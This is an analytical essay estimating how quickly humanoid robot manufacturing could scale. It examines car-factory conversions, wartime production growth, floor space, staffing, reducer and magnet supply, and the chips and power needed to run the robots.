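The 50% allows for capacity lost in the conversion. Todd rounds the result up to a billion and suggests that the car industry could reach that level in perhaps under five years, since carmakers switched to making planes and tanks within a few years in the Second World War. In effect, he assumes that the capacity used to make one car could make about nine robots. He offers this as an order-of-magnitude estimate and asks readers who know manufacturing how feasible it is.

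A product's weight is a poor guide to how hard it is to make, though it roughly indicates how much metal is needed. A press can stamp a large car panel in seconds, while a robot hand weighing far less contains motors, sensors and joints that someone has to assemble and test. The Iron humanoid from the Chinese carmaker XPeng has 76 degrees of freedom (independent movements) across its body and 21 in each hand, according to Primary Ignition's *Xpeng Iron Robot Production Line Commissioned Before Mass Output Begins* (2026). When readers raised this problem, Todd agreed that he should have allowed a factor of two for the extra processing, which would lower his estimate to about 420 million.

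An estimate based on floor space is much lower. Denain and Rivière find that car factories make about 0.1 vehicles per square foot per year and estimate about 0.09 for humanoids. At those rates, the floor space that now produces 90 million cars would produce about 81 million robots, a tenth of Todd's figure. His estimate would require 0.94 robots per square foot per year. Factories may well make more robots per square foot as they gain experience, since a robot's parts are smaller and lighter than a car's, but a tenfold improvement is a lot to assume.

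One reader of Todd's post objected to the comparison with cars, arguing that electric cars are simple machines with loose tolerances, while a humanoid resembles a surgical robot, which workers build by hand and calibrate joint by joint. The reader expected the move from laboratory to mass production to take 20 years. Others thought the two were similar, because cars and robots both use batteries, motors, chips and sensors, and neither needs a clean room. Chinese factories now assemble humanoids on production lines, so 20 years looks too pessimistic. But the reader also argued that the final assembly plant is rarely the bottleneck, because it depends on layers of suppliers that take years to develop, and Tesla's experience supports that.

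Todd's calculation also uses every car factory in the world, so nobody could buy a new car. He replied to this objection that converting half of them would still give half a billion robots. But each plant that stopped making cars would make cars scarcer and more expensive, giving the remaining plants more reason to keep making them. In wartime, governments could order the switch. Smaller targets would avoid most of this problem. Using Denain and Rivière's densities, making 10 million robots a year would take about an eighth of the world's car-factory floor space and reduce car production by about 11 million a year.

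### What happened when carmakers tried

Tesla's plant in Fremont, California, is the first large test of converting car lines to build humanoid robots. Tesla stopped making its Model S and Model X there in early May 2026, according to Basenor's *Tesla Converts Fremont Model S/X Lines to Optimus Production*, a vendor's blog post. It dismantled the old lines in 46 days, according to a Russian news report, *Tesla запустила серийное производство человекоподобных роботов Optimus в Калифорнии* (2026). On 21 October Tesla's chief executive, Elon Musk, told investors that "early production" of the Optimus humanoid had started.

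The conversion therefore took at most five and a half months, compared with the four months Electrek reported as the plan. But reaching full output will take much longer. Owens (2026) reports in *Tesla begins humanoid production in California* that most of a line designed for a million robots a year is in place, and that Musk expects it to take "a year, maybe longer" to reach that rate. By the company's own forecast, at least a year and a half will pass between the last car and full production of robots. That forecast may be optimistic. According to Electrek, Musk promised in January 2025 that Tesla would make 10,000 Optimus robots that year, and admitted a year later that none were doing useful work. Tesla's Cybertruck took over a year to go from first production to meaningful volume, even though the company already had experience making cars.

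Tesla kept the building but not the car lines, and it could not rely on its car suppliers. In a transcript published by AllMind AI, Musk says "with Optimus, there is no supply chain", so Tesla had to create one or make the parts itself. He expected the early increase in output to be "quite flat and long" because so many parts are new. The Russian report says Tesla still has to sort out about 10,000 components and production parts, and that the hands and the supply of magnets from China remain problems. Tesla is still changing parts of the design, according to cash.ch's *Musk schwärmt nach Tesla-Gewinneinbruch von Robotern*.

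Fremont's million robots a year is only a design figure for now, but if the plant reaches it, floor space will look like too cautious a measure. Tesla's *TSLA Q1 2026 Update* (2026) puts the same plant's capacity for Model 3 and Model Y cars at just over 550,000 a year. Making a million robots a year in another part of the site would suggest that a robot needs much less factory than a car, as Todd assumed.

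XPeng had even less to convert. On 8 September 2026 it opened an automated line for its humanoid robot, Iron, where machines do more than 80% of the core manufacturing processes, according to Primary Ignition. Its chairman said the company had created its robot lines "from scratch with no precedent to follow". Mass production is due by the end of 2026, according to *XPeng starts IRON humanoid robot production as Tesla Optimus stalls* (Lambert, 2026), but no Iron had reached a paying customer when the line opened. Judging by these two companies, carmakers can contribute money, buildings and engineers to a robot boom, but little ready-to-use equipment.

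### Growth after sudden demand shocks

Daniel Kokotajlo, who forecasts AI progress, replied to Todd by imagining another world war in which everyone thought humanoids were the key to winning. From a quick look at the data, he judged that wartime output of combat aircraft had at first grown tenfold in one or two years and then roughly doubled each year. He guessed that humanoid output in such a war might grow tenfold a year, which would take it from 10,000 to a billion in five years.

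Todd mostly agreed, but pointed out that wartime factories had not sustained tenfold growth for five years. He thought early profit margins of 90 to 99% would give robot makers a huge incentive, though incentives and coordination were probably stronger in the war. He also suspected a modern robot factory differs more from a car factory than a 1940s aircraft factory did. Both men thought growth could be about five times faster with superintelligent AI in charge.

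Todd's doubt about the five years matters because output would take twelve years to grow from 10,000 to a billion if it rose tenfold a year for only two years and then doubled each year. After five years it would have reached 8 million.

Denain and Rivière compare six cases by their annual multiplier, one year's output divided by the previous year's. In the table, the acceleration is the multiplier after the shock divided by the multiplier before it. The last column converts the later multiplier into a doubling time for annual output.

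| Case | Multiplier before | Multiplier after | Acceleration | Doubling time after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US fighter planes, Second World War | 1.25 | 2.8 | 2.2 | 8 months |
| US tanks, Second World War | 2.57 | 4.47 | 1.7 | 6 months |
| Soviet tanks, Second World War | 1.32 | 1.91 | 1.4 | 13 months |
| US synthetic rubber, Second World War | about 1.0 | 4.65 | 4.7 | 5 months |
| Attack drones worldwide, war in Ukraine | 1.11 | 1.32 | 1.2 | 30 months |
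| US and EU artillery shells, war in Ukraine | about 1.0 | 1.7 | 1.7 | 16 months |

Denain and Rivière conclude that in the most comparable cases, a demand shock made the multiplier 1.4 to 2.2 times larger. Soviet tanks were at the bottom of that range and American fighters at the top, with American tanks and artillery shells in between. Synthetic rubber was far above that range, but the industry started from almost nothing and took four years to build, even with massive government funding.

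Attack drones, at 32% growth a year, are below the range, although they are often held up as a model of fast production. A pilot steers these small drones by watching the view from an onboard camera. Denain and Rivière describe how the drones' makers began in workshops, without conventional factories, and reached more than 2 million a year. The 32% rate seems slow for such a rise, but the row covers world output, which may hide much faster growth in Ukraine.

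Denain and Rivière apply the range to robots by multiplying the current annual growth factor by 1.4 to 2.2. Quadruped output doubles every ten months, which is a growth factor of 2.3. A shock would raise that to between 3.2 and 5.1, so output would double every five to seven months, close to their estimate of five to eight. For arms, wheeled robots and drones, they estimate 10 to 16 months. The same calculation gives 8 to 16 months for wheeled robots and drones, but arm output is growing so slowly that, with the 1.4 multiplier, it would take about 20 months to double.

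For products that are already growing fast, the upper end of the range exceeds every case in the table. A multiplier of 5.1 for quadrupeds would be higher than synthetic rubber's. Denain and Rivière assume that humanoid output will be doubling about every nine months by the end of 2027, a multiplier of 2.5. A shock at the top of the range would raise this to 5.5. The nearest precedent is American tank production, which was already growing 2.57-fold a year and had an acceleration of 1.7. The same acceleration would give humanoids a multiplier of about 4.3 and a doubling time of just under six months.

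None of these growth rates would bring output to a billion robots a year within five years. Starting from 10,000 robots a year, reaching a billion would take about eight years at the growth rate of American tank production and eleven at that of American fighter production. Sustaining such growth for that long would be unusual, although Denain and Rivière find that it can last for years if demand does.

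Robots that could replace most manual workers might create more demand than any of these wars did, and so attract more money. But wartime governments could order whole industries to switch production, while a robot company has to outbid others for workers, buildings and machine tools. Investors also have reason to be cautious, because wartime production collapsed as soon as demand disappeared.

### How long a factory takes

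Even with unlimited money, a robot maker has to put up a building, install and test the equipment, work out the process and train the staff. Denain and Rivière estimate how long this takes:

| Route | Time until production starts | Example |
|---|---|---|
| New factory in China | 6–9 months at best, usually 10–12 | Tesla's Shanghai plant made trial cars 8 months after groundbreaking |
| New factory in most Western countries | 2 years or more | |
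| Refit of an American car plant | 6–10 months | Ford's 3-million-square-foot Louisville plant switched to electric cars in 8–10 months |

Converting old plants therefore saves more than a year in the West, but little or nothing in China, where a new factory can open just as quickly. Ford's case is only a rough guide to robot factories, because the plant made cars before and after the refit. Even so, Fremont made a much bigger change of product in five and a half months, slightly below the range for a refit.

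Two robot makers report similar or shorter times. UBTECH says it raised its capacity from 1,000 to 10,000 robots a year in under nine months, according to NDTV's *One Robot Every 10 Minutes*. 1X set up its factory in Hayward, California, in three months and hired more than 200 people after receiving its final permits in January 2026, according to 1X's *NEO Factory* (2026). 1X presumably fitted out an existing building, since three months is too short to construct an ordinary factory. Small robot plants can use ordinary industrial buildings, so the two-year Western figure may be too pessimistic for the first few. Ten or twenty plants the size of a large car factory would be much harder to fit into vacant buildings.

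These times cover only the start of production. Musk expects Fremont to need at least another year to reach full speed. If other converted plants do too, an American car plant that began refitting on the day of a demand shock would reach full output 18 to 22 months later at the earliest. Denain and Rivière conclude that output could not rise much above its current trend until new factories opened. This may be too pessimistic, because existing plants run far below capacity.

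### Floor space and staff for ten million robots

Denain and Rivière base their floor-space estimate on RoboFab, a factory where the American company Agility Robotics makes its Digit humanoid. RoboFab covers 70,000 square feet and has a target of 10,000 robots a year. Assuming that it will really achieve 60% of that target gives:

6,000 robots ÷ 70,000 square feet ≈ 0.09 robots per square foot per year

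10 million robots ÷ 0.09 ≈ 110 million square feet

That is about 20 factories the size of Tesla's plant in Texas. The estimate depends on the assumption that RoboFab will one day make 6,000 robots a year in its current space, at least twelve times the 150 to 500 that Denain and Rivière estimate it makes now. At RoboFab's current output per square foot, making 10 million robots a year would take 1.4 to 4.7 billion square feet, more than the whole car industry uses. The assumption is plausible mainly because car factories, and a quadruped factory that Denain and Rivière also examined, have outputs per square foot close to the assumed one.

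Newer plants provide a check on the estimate, though their capacities are claimed, not demonstrated. UBTECH's factory in Liuzhou covers 14,000 square metres, or about 151,000 square feet, according to Global Times. The Hayward factory covers 58,000 square feet. All three companies claim a capacity of 10,000 robots a year.

| Factory | Floor area (square feet) | Robots per square foot per year at stated capacity | Area for 10 million a year (square feet) |
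|---|---|---|---|
| UBTECH, Liuzhou | 151,000 | 0.07 | 151 million |
| Agility's RoboFab, at 60% of its target | 70,000 | 0.09 | 117 million |
| Agility's RoboFab, at its full target | 70,000 | 0.14 | 70 million |
| 1X, Hayward | 58,000 | 0.17 | 58 million |

The results range from about half of Denain and Rivière's 110 million square feet to slightly more than a third above it. Hayward's density may be too high, because 1X in one passage counts a second factory, in San Carlos, towards the 10,000 robots that The Next Web's *OpenAI-backed 1X opens California factory targeting 10,000 home humanoid robots* attributes to Hayward alone. But 1X also makes motors, batteries and hands on site, which takes space that an assembly plant wouldn't need.

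A vehicle factory in the same town makes fewer units per square foot. Zoox, Amazon's self-driving taxi company, has a 220,000-square-foot plant there that will eventually make more than 10,000 vehicles a year (Mathews, 2025, *Amazon-owned Zoox just opened a 220,000-square-foot manufacturing facility*). That is about 0.05 vehicles per square foot a year, half of Denain and Rivière's figure for car plants.

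Stated capacity also depends on how many hours the line runs. At one robot every ten minutes, Liuzhou reaches its 10,000 a year in about 1,700 hours. Another Chinese line, run by Dongfang Precision for Leju, has the same stated capacity but makes one robot every 30 minutes, according to Fox News' *Humanoid robots hit mass production in China*, so it must run for 5,000 hours. If Liuzhou ran around the clock at its advertised pace, it would make about 52,000 robots a year, or 0.35 per square foot. At that rate, making 10 million robots a year would take less than 30 million square feet.

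It is unknown whether the Liuzhou factory could keep up that pace. Each robot spends more than four hours in testing, according to Global Times, so to finish one every ten minutes, the factory needs room to test at least 24 at once. Its automated warehouse holds 112 robots, about 19 hours of output at that pace. The floor-space estimate could be several times too high if lines run at night, or many times too low if factories never reach their targets.

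The number of workers is less certain than the floor area. Denain and Rivière assume that building each of the 20 large factories would take 2,000 people, or 40,000 in total. That is about the labour needed to build seven gigawatts of data centres, at the earlier estimate of 6,000 worker-years per gigawatt. They assume that running the factories would take one to three times as many people as building them, or 40,000 to 120,000. The ratio is typically about one for battery plants and two to three for car plants. Most of the jobs need no advanced skills, so the factories could train their staff during construction.

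Staffing at actual humanoid factories suggests much higher numbers. The plan for RoboFab is to employ 500 people, and 1X already had more than 200 employees at Hayward in April 2026.

| Basis for the estimate | Robots per worker per year | Workers for 10 million a year |
|---|---|---|
| Battery plants | 250 | 40,000 |
| Car plants | 83–125 | 80,000–120,000 |
| 1X at Hayward, if it makes 10,000 a year with 200 staff | 50 | 200,000 |
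| RoboFab's planned staff, making 6,000 a year | 12 | 830,000 |

Denain and Rivière note that RoboFab's staffing would give a number above the range for car plants, but argue that bigger factories would need fewer people per robot. The number of people per robot would have to fall at least sevenfold to bring RoboFab's figure down to 120,000. This is possible, since UBTECH and XPeng have already automated much of the handling or assembly, but no humanoid factory has achieved it. None of the figures includes all the workers who would make the parts, though 1X's comes closest because 1X makes so many of its own parts.

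The robots could supply far more labour than even 830,000 workers. At half human speed and 70% uptime, 10 million robots would do the work of 3.5 million people if they ran for a single shift, or about 15 million if they ran around the clock. If robots worked that well, a shortage of factory staff would slow the boom but not make it uneconomic.

### Capacity on paper and robots made

A factory's stated capacity may describe a finished line, a line still being installed or a goal. Sales at Agility's RoboFab are far below its stated capacity. Agility sold no robots in the first half of 2026 and reported total revenue of $174,362, according to Nexithon Technologies' *The Humanoid Deployment Ledger* (2026). An order for 1,000 robots from a related company, due to ship in 2027, would fill a tenth of RoboFab's stated annual capacity.

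The Liuzhou factory started production on 12 September 2026, so there is no full-year output figure yet. UBTECH's earlier sales give some idea of demand. The company sold 16,123 humanoids in the first half of 2026, according to Gasgoo's *One Unit Rolls Off Every 10 Minutes* (2026), but only 921 were full-size. Liuzhou mainly makes industrial models, so full-size sales would have to be more than five times that rate to keep it busy on one shift. They might reach that level soon, since they were about 20 times higher than a year before.

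UBTECH's total also shows how uncertain the market counts are. Smart Analytics Global estimates that about 19,000 humanoids were shipped worldwide in the same six months, including 14,300 from AgiBot and Unitree. That leaves about 4,700 for all other makers, so the estimate must leave out most of UBTECH's smaller robots or count them differently.

1X says its Hayward factory had made 17,000 motors by the end of April 2026. Each hand of its Neo humanoid has 22 degrees of freedom, so a pair of hands needs 44 motors if each degree of freedom takes one. The 17,000 motors would then be enough for the hands of fewer than 400 robots, with none left for the arms or legs. The factory had been open for only a few months and could still meet its target, but its output was far from 10,000 robots a year. 1X reserved most of the early robots for its own staff to test at home.

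Tesla's Fremont line is designed to make a million robots a year, more than 60 times the world's humanoid output in 2025 and 25 times the combined stated capacity of RoboFab, Liuzhou, Hayward and the Leju line. Any total of announced capacity therefore depends almost entirely on Fremont. Tesla has not said how many robots the line has made, as Tesla Mag's *Optimus* points out.

Small consumer robots are the main exception to this pattern of high capacity and low output. Zhang reported, citing the company, that PrimeBOT finished 5,000 in two weeks. This shows how quickly output can grow when the product is cheap and there are orders for it. Factory space did not limit production of full-size industrial humanoids in 2026. If demand jumped, factories could at first raise output by filling idle lines and adding shifts, as long as suppliers could deliver enough speed reducers, the precision gearboxes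 between motors and joints.

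## Parts, materials and chips that limit output

The world's suppliers make enough speed reducers for about 500,000 humanoids a year, roughly 30 times the number built in 2025. A few other parts would run short before output reached several million. Measured by weight, the supply of magnets for robot motors is plentiful, but most come from China, which can restrict exports. Chips are the hardest input to judge, because the highest estimates of how much computing a robot needs are ten thousand times the lowest.

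### What is inside a robot

A robot moves its joints with actuators. In a rotary actuator, an electric motor spins fast but produces little turning force, or torque. A reducer slows the rotation and multiplies the torque, so a small motor can lift a heavy limb. An encoder measures the joint's angle, and many designs add a torque sensor. In a linear actuator, a screw converts the motor's rotation into a straight push or pull. Motion controllers set how far and how fast each motor moves.

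Denain and Rivière count 20 to 40 reducers in a humanoid, which also carries a battery, cameras and a computer. A typical industrial arm has six joints, each with a motor and a reducer, and it runs on mains power with its controller in a cabinet beside it. A humanoid therefore uses as many reducers as three to seven arms, though an arm that lifts car bodies needs much bigger ones. Humanoid Guide's *Schaeffler targets 2027 for humanoid gearbox production* cites an estimate that actuators account for about half the cost of making a humanoid.

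### Three types of reducer

In a planetary reducer, the motor drives a central gear, which turns several smaller gears that roll around the inside of a toothed ring. The frame holding these smaller gears turns more slowly than the motor and moves the joint. Humanoids use planetary reducers in weight-bearing joints, such as those in the thighs.

In a cycloidal reducer, an off-centre shaft pushes a lobed disc around the inside of a ring of pins. The disc rotates only slightly with each turn of the shaft. Many pins share the load, so the gear is stiff and withstands shocks. The RV reducer, common in large industrial arms, combines a planetary stage with a cycloidal one.

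In a strain wave gear, also called a harmonic drive, an oval plug turns inside a thin, flexible metal cup and bends it so that the cup's outer teeth mesh with a rigid ring at two opposite points. The ring has slightly more teeth than the cup. If the cup has 200 teeth and the ring 202, each full turn of the plug moves the cup by two teeth, a speed reduction of 100 to 1. The gear is small and light for such a large reduction, which suits it to wrists and fingers. Strain wave gears are also common in industrial robots, according to AGMA (2025), the American gear makers' association.

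### The ceiling on humanoid output

Denain and Rivière estimate how many robots the existing supply of each part could support:

robots per year = world output of the part ÷ number of those parts per robot

| Reducer | World output per year | Number per humanoid | Humanoids per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Planetary | 3 million | 6 | 500,000 |
| Cycloidal and RV | 2 million | 4 | 500,000 |
| Strain wave | 12 million | 12 | 1 million |

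The figure of 12 strain wave gears per humanoid comes from the ceiling of 1 million. The total of 22 reducers is near the low end of the 20 to 40 range because the parts list describes a low- to mid-range robot.

The calculation assumes that humanoids get every reducer made, but other machines already use them. If the average industrial robot has three cycloidal reducers, the 603,000 robots that factories installed in 2025 used about 1.8 million of the 2 million made. The rest would be enough for fewer than 50,000 humanoids. Humanoid makers could outbid other buyers, but those buyers are large companies. AGMA says four firms, ABB, FANUC, KUKA and Yaskawa, have about 75% of the industrial robot market.

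Humanoid makers may not need cycloidal reducers. According to *Interact Analysis examines market outlook for gearboxes and geared motors*, they have so far tested and chosen these gears only for specific models, mainly at the waist, hip and knee. The article forecasts that strain wave and planetary gears will remain dominant in 2030. But even without cycloidal reducers, the supply of planetary gears would still limit output to 500,000 humanoids. If designers could use any of the 15 million planetary and strain wave gears in any of the 22 joints, the limit would rise only to about 680,000.

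The figures for world output are also uncertain. Nabtesco's *New plant for production of precision gears* describes the Japanese company's plan to double its capacity to two million gearboxes a year by 2026. That would equal Denain and Rivière's estimate of world output of cycloidal and RV gearboxes. The estimate could be too low, but Nabtesco may also have fallen behind its plan or be producing less than its capacity.

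### Hands and legs

Denain and Rivière's parts list doesn't include highly dexterous hands, which could more than triple the number of reducers per robot. They estimate that Tesla's current Optimus has roughly 50 actuators per hand, compared with 22 degrees of freedom in each of Neo's hands. The table shows how the supply of strain wave gears would limit robot output if every finger movement needed its own gear.

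| Hands | Strain wave gears per robot | Humanoids per year |
|---|---|---|
| Simple hands, as in the parts list | 12 | 1 million |
| 22 geared movements per hand | 56 | 214,000 |
| 50 geared movements per hand | 112 | 107,000 |

The last two rows are rough because finger gears are much smaller than elbow gears. Factories that make the larger sizes may not be able to switch to the smaller ones, which would limit output further. Designers can also avoid strain wave gears in the fingers by using cords to pull the fingers or by using small planetary gears.

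Simpler designs would allow more robots to be built from the same supply of parts. A wheeled robot with two seven-jointed arms and plain grippers could use 14 strain wave gears and none of the planetary or cycloidal reducers that humanoids need in their legs. Current output of strain wave gears would be enough for about 850,000 of these robots a year, or 1.7 million if each had only one arm.

How much dexterity robots need depends partly on software. Denain and Rivière note that the American company Physical Intelligence has done high-precision tasks with simple grippers, and that warehouse work and light manufacturing don't require full dexterity. A reader replying to Todd cited a student-built robot that cooks a meal without sensitive fingers. Its parts cost about $30,000, or $20,000 without the equipment for remote control. A person was operating it, so it shows what the hardware can do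 when the intelligence controlling it is good enough.

### Sensors, screws and motors

Other parts would become scarce once output reached millions of robots a year. The table shows Denain and Rivière's ceilings and how much the supply of each part would have to grow to support 10 million humanoids a year.

| Part | Humanoids per year at current output | Growth needed for 10 million |
|---|---|---|
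| Torque sensors | 1.25 million | 8-fold |
| High-resolution encoders | 1.25 million | 8-fold |
| Planetary roller screws | 1.5 million | 7-fold |
| Ball screws | 2.5 million | 4-fold |
| Lead screws | 2.5 million | 4-fold |
| Motion controllers | 3.75 million | 3-fold |
| Servo motors | about 4.5 million | 2-fold |

Production of planetary reducers would need to grow 20-fold. But a fourfold increase in reducers alone, which would raise the ceiling to 2 million humanoids, would already make torque sensors, encoders and roller screws the limiting parts, so their makers would have to expand at the same time.

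Some of these parts may limit output less than the figures suggest. Denain and Rivière think true output is probably higher than their estimates, because manufacturers publish little data. Designers can also substitute one part for another. A robot can estimate torque from the current its motor draws instead of measuring it with a sensor, though less precisely, and a humanoid with only rotary joints needs no roller screws but uses more reducers.

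Most other parts are abundant. Each year the world makes about 7 billion cameras, 31 billion miniature motion and pressure sensors, tens of billions of bearings, and about 2 billion kilowatt-hours of batteries. If each robot had three 2-kilowatt-hour packs to swap during the day, 10 million robots would need 60 million kilowatt-hours, or 3% of annual battery production.

### How fast reducer output could grow

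Denain and Rivière expect reducer output under present expansion plans to at least double by 2028 and quadruple by 2030, enough for 1.5 to 3 million humanoids a year. They consider a 10- to 30-fold increase plausible after a demand shock, enough for 5 to 15 million a year. Growing that much in the three years from the end of 2027 would require output to multiply by 2.2 to 3.1 every year. The higher rate is slightly above the wartime growth rate of American fighter production.

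Their main reason for optimism is that reducers are much easier to make than chips, because they need accuracy to within micrometres rather than nanometres and don't require clean rooms. Even so, a new production line needs a series of specialised machines. EMAG, a German machine-tool maker, lists the steps as turning, grinding and several methods of cutting gear teeth, followed by measurement and inspection. If reducer makers all expanded at once, they would compete for the same machine tools.

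Past expansions give some idea of how fast production capacity can grow. In October 2021 the Japanese company Harmonic Drive Systems announced that it would raise output at one plant from 150,000 to 220,000 strain wave gears a month within ten months (*Notice Regarding Investment to Increase Production Capacity at Ariake Plant*, 2021). At 12 gears per robot, 220,000 a month would supply 220,000 humanoids a year. Nabtesco planned a slower expansion, doubling capacity about four years after starting construction in 2022.

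The newer announcements are mostly small compared with what a boom would need:

| Company | Announcement | What it would mean for humanoids |
|---|---|---|
| Schaeffler (Germany) | Mass production of strain wave gears for humanoids from 2027 | Its past output of about 200,000 a year would supply 17,000 |
| GearKo | Capacity for planetary and strain wave gears up from 400,000 to 1 million a year | About 55,000 at 18 gears each |
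| Harmonic Drive Systems (Japan) | Agreement in September 2026 to develop a resin strain wave gear | None yet |
| MISUMI (Japan) | ¥2 billion (about $13 million) for more component capacity, announced in January 2026 | Unclear |

Schaeffler has made more than 2 million of these gears in ten years, according to The Robot Report, but has not said how many it will make for humanoids. It forms the metal, which could be much faster than cutting every tooth. GearKo gives capacity figures without a date. The resin gear listed by Daiwa Investor Relations could be cheap to mould if plastic proves strong enough. MISUMI, which makes a wide range of machine parts, says in a press release carried by Ubergizmo that the investment is mainly a response to demand for equipment that makes data-centre components. It also hopes to serve the humanoid market.

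Much of the growth will probably come from China. Leaderdrive, the country's largest maker of strain wave gears, has 30 to 40% of the Chinese market and supplies AgiBot and UBTECH, according to Humanoid Guide's *Leaderdrive harmonic reducers surge as humanoid demand lifts shares*. *The Technical Gap in Chinese Robot Reducers*, a trade blog post, argues that Chinese strain wave gears now match foreign ones but that Chinese robot makers still depend on foreign suppliers for RV reducers. If so, humanoid makers in China have another reason to avoid cycloidal designs.

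### Magnets and dependence on China

The ceiling calculation assumes that parts can go wherever robot makers want them. For rare-earth magnets, that depends on the Chinese government, because China makes roughly nine-tenths of them. These magnets contain neodymium and make it possible to build small, powerful motors.

The amount of rare earths needed isn't the main problem. A humanoid's motors probably contain between a few hundred grams and a few kilograms of magnets. With 2 kg of magnets each, 10 million robots would need 20,000 tonnes, containing about 6,000 tonnes of rare earths. Binder puts world production of rare-earth oxides at about 390,000 tonnes in 2024, so the robots would use less than 2% of a year's output.

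Dysprosium, which keeps magnets working at high temperatures, is scarcer. It makes up 2 to 4% of heat-resistant magnets, so 10 million robots would need 400 to 800 tonnes if all their magnets were of this kind. Rare earths occur mixed together, and Binder estimates that miners would have to extract 50 to 100 tonnes of material for each extra tonne of dysprosium. That comes to 20,000 to 80,000 tonnes, or 5 to 20% of present rare-earth output. Motors that stay cool can use less dysprosium or none.

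Export controls could stop production much sooner than a shortage of ore would. Since April 2025, China has required export licences for seven rare earths, including dysprosium, and for magnets that contain them. In October 2025 it announced wider controls that would also have covered some goods made abroad with Chinese materials. It suspended these a month later, until 10 November 2026, but kept the April licensing rules. Magnets were still a problem for Tesla's Optimus line in October 2026.

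A company that can't get rare-earth magnets could use magnets made of ferrite, a cheap iron-based material. Ferrite magnets store only about a tenth as much magnetic energy, so the motors would have to be much larger and heavier. The extra size and weight might be acceptable in the base of a fixed arm, but they are a bigger problem in a humanoid, which has to carry its motors.

Robot makers outside China can buy reducers from Japan and Germany, but they depend on Chinese suppliers for much else. McKinsey's *Japan’s $100 billion opportunity in general-purpose robotics* describes China as a leading supplier of many critical robot components. The US government has been investigating imports of robots, industrial machinery and their parts, according to a public comment from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University. If the investigation leads to tariffs on parts, assembling robots in the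 United States will cost more.

### Computing and power for each robot

A robot that can do most manual work also needs a capable AI system to control it. Binder assumes that this system runs in a data centre and needs 1 PFLOP/s, or 10¹⁵ calculations a second, for each robot that works continuously. A server with eight AI chips provides about 30 PFLOP/s and draws about 12 kW, so:

10 million robots × 1 PFLOP/s ÷ 30 PFLOP/s per server ≈ 330,000 servers

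330,000 servers × 12 kW ≈ 4 GW

The servers would contain about 2.7 million chips and use as much power as three or four data centres the size of Stargate Abilene. The robots' bodies would need another 10 GW at Binder's figure of 1 kW each. RethinkX's *How much electricity would a billion robots require* (2026) assumes 10 kWh a day (an average of 0.42 kW), which would reduce the bodies' demand to about 4 GW. Even with the higher figure, the servers and bodies together would need 14 GW, only about 0.4% of the world's electricity generation in 2025. The data centres would be harder to supply than the bodies, because each needs a very large grid connection in one place.

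On these assumptions, computing is affordable. Binder puts the full cost of a server, including its share of the building, cooling and power equipment, at $425,000. If 30 robots share a server, that comes to about $14,000 each, roughly half the price of a $30,000 robot. Renting the chips at $2.50 an hour each would cost about $0.67 per robot-hour, far below the $10 that Todd initially allows.

The weak point is the 1 PFLOP/s. Binder takes it from a 2020 estimate by the philosopher Joseph Carlsmith of the computing needed to match a human brain, and the plausible range covers four orders of magnitude. Spread evenly around 1 PFLOP/s, the range has these consequences:

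| Computing per robot | Servers for 10 million robots | Power for servers | Data-centre cost per robot |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 PFLOP/s | 3,300 | 0.04 GW | $140 |
| 1 PFLOP/s | 330,000 | 4 GW | $14,000 |
| 100 PFLOP/s | 33 million | 400 GW | $1.4 million |

In the bottom row, the servers would use about seven times as much electricity as all the world's data centres did in 2025 (485 terawatt-hours, according to an International Energy Agency figure cited by RethinkX). Computing would cost far more than the robots, whereas in the top row it would hardly matter. Binder expects AI designed for particular tasks to need less computing than a brain, and folding napkins or loading bearings doesn't require everything a brain can do. But a robot on a building site faces many more situations, and nobody has yet built the system that would control it.

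### Whether advanced chips would be the bottleneck

In *The AI industrial explosion part 2*, Binder concludes that making robots would not be a significant constraint on a fully automated economy, compared with producing energy and raw materials. He does not model chips separately. A reader of the series objected that doubling the output of the most advanced chips might be the main obstacle to doubling everything else, because the chip industry is complex and slow to expand.

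Binder replied that chips are only a small part of the physical capital such an economy needs, even on pessimistic assumptions about their cost. If a chip plant takes longer to build than other factories, the economy can start building more of them earlier. He added that his model was about how fast the economy could grow once its mix of factories had shifted towards rapid growth, not how fast it could grow with today's mix. He acknowledged that he had not studied chips in detail and that a bottleneck might be hidden inside one of the model's broader industries.

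The first part of this reply is weak, because a cheap input can still limit output. Advanced chips, for example, can't be made without ASML's extreme ultraviolet (EUV) lithography machines. Dylan Patel, founder of the research firm SemiAnalysis, told the Dwarkesh Podcast that a gigawatt of AI computing costs about $50 billion and requires about three and a half EUV machines, which together cost $1.2 billion. That is just over 2% of the total. Longport reports that Patel expects ASML's output of fewer than 100 machines a year to become the ultimate limit on AI computing after 2028.

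*Why AGI may not significantly accelerate chip manufacturing*, by an engineer who develops AI for a Samsung chip plant in the United States, considers a case in which AI does all office work at ten times human speed and capable humanoids are also available. Even then, the engineer expects annual growth in advanced chip capacity to rise only from 14% to between 16.8% and 18.2% over the next two to three years. At those rates, capacity would double in a little over four years instead of just over five.

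The argument is that much of the work of making chips, and the machines that produce them, can't be hurried. ASML's chipmaking machines take four to five months to assemble, or seven to nine including installation, and customers wait 12 to 18 months for delivery. A wafer can spend months going through thousands of steps. To find out why some chips fail, engineers have to run real wafers, change the settings and try again, which has taken leading plants one to two years. AI could analyse each batch faster but would still have to wait for the next one. Humanoids would add little, because chip plants are already highly automated.

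The engineer calls the 20 to 30% acceleration a guess, and it may be too low. *Weekly AI Bottleneck Intelligence*, an investor newsletter, reports that ASML intends to expand capacity for its standard EUV machines by about 30% in 2027, which is much faster than 14% and comes before any large demand from robots. The essay says that an increase to more than 200 machines a year within two years would be a reason to change its conclusion, but ASML isn't planning anything like that. The essay also gives ASML's output as about 65 EUV machines a year in one place and 65 a quarter in another, and only the annual figure fits Patel's.

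A shortage of skilled people may limit chip production more than a shortage of machines. *Scaling Limits to AI Chip Production*, by Negele, Heim and Ruschhaupt, found that it would probably keep the chips made by 2034 from providing more than 10³⁶ calculations in total. That limit would not hold back robots, because 10 million of them running at 1 PFLOP/s each would perform about 3 × 10²⁹ calculations a year, less than a millionth of the total. The Samsung engineer is less worried about staff, because entry-level technicians can be trained in 8 to 10 weeks and AI could improve the training.

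Making chips for the first 10 million robots a year would take a manageable number of EUV machines. If Patel's three and a half machines can make a gigawatt's worth of chips in a year, 14 could supply the 4 GW that those robots need. That is about a fifth of the roughly 65 machines that ASML makes annually, and the same 14 could supply another 10 million robots the following year. If each robot needed about 5 PFLOP/s instead of 1, making the chips would take about a full year of ASML's output. At 100 PFLOP/s, it would take about 1,400 machines, and chips would be a much tighter limit than reducers.

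The reader who objected to Binder suggested that chips might become the bottleneck after the fourth doubling of robot output, rather than the first. Four doublings from 10 million would bring output to 160 million robots a year. If each robot needed 1 PFLOP/s, making their chips would take about 220 EUV machines, which is more than ASML now produces in three years.

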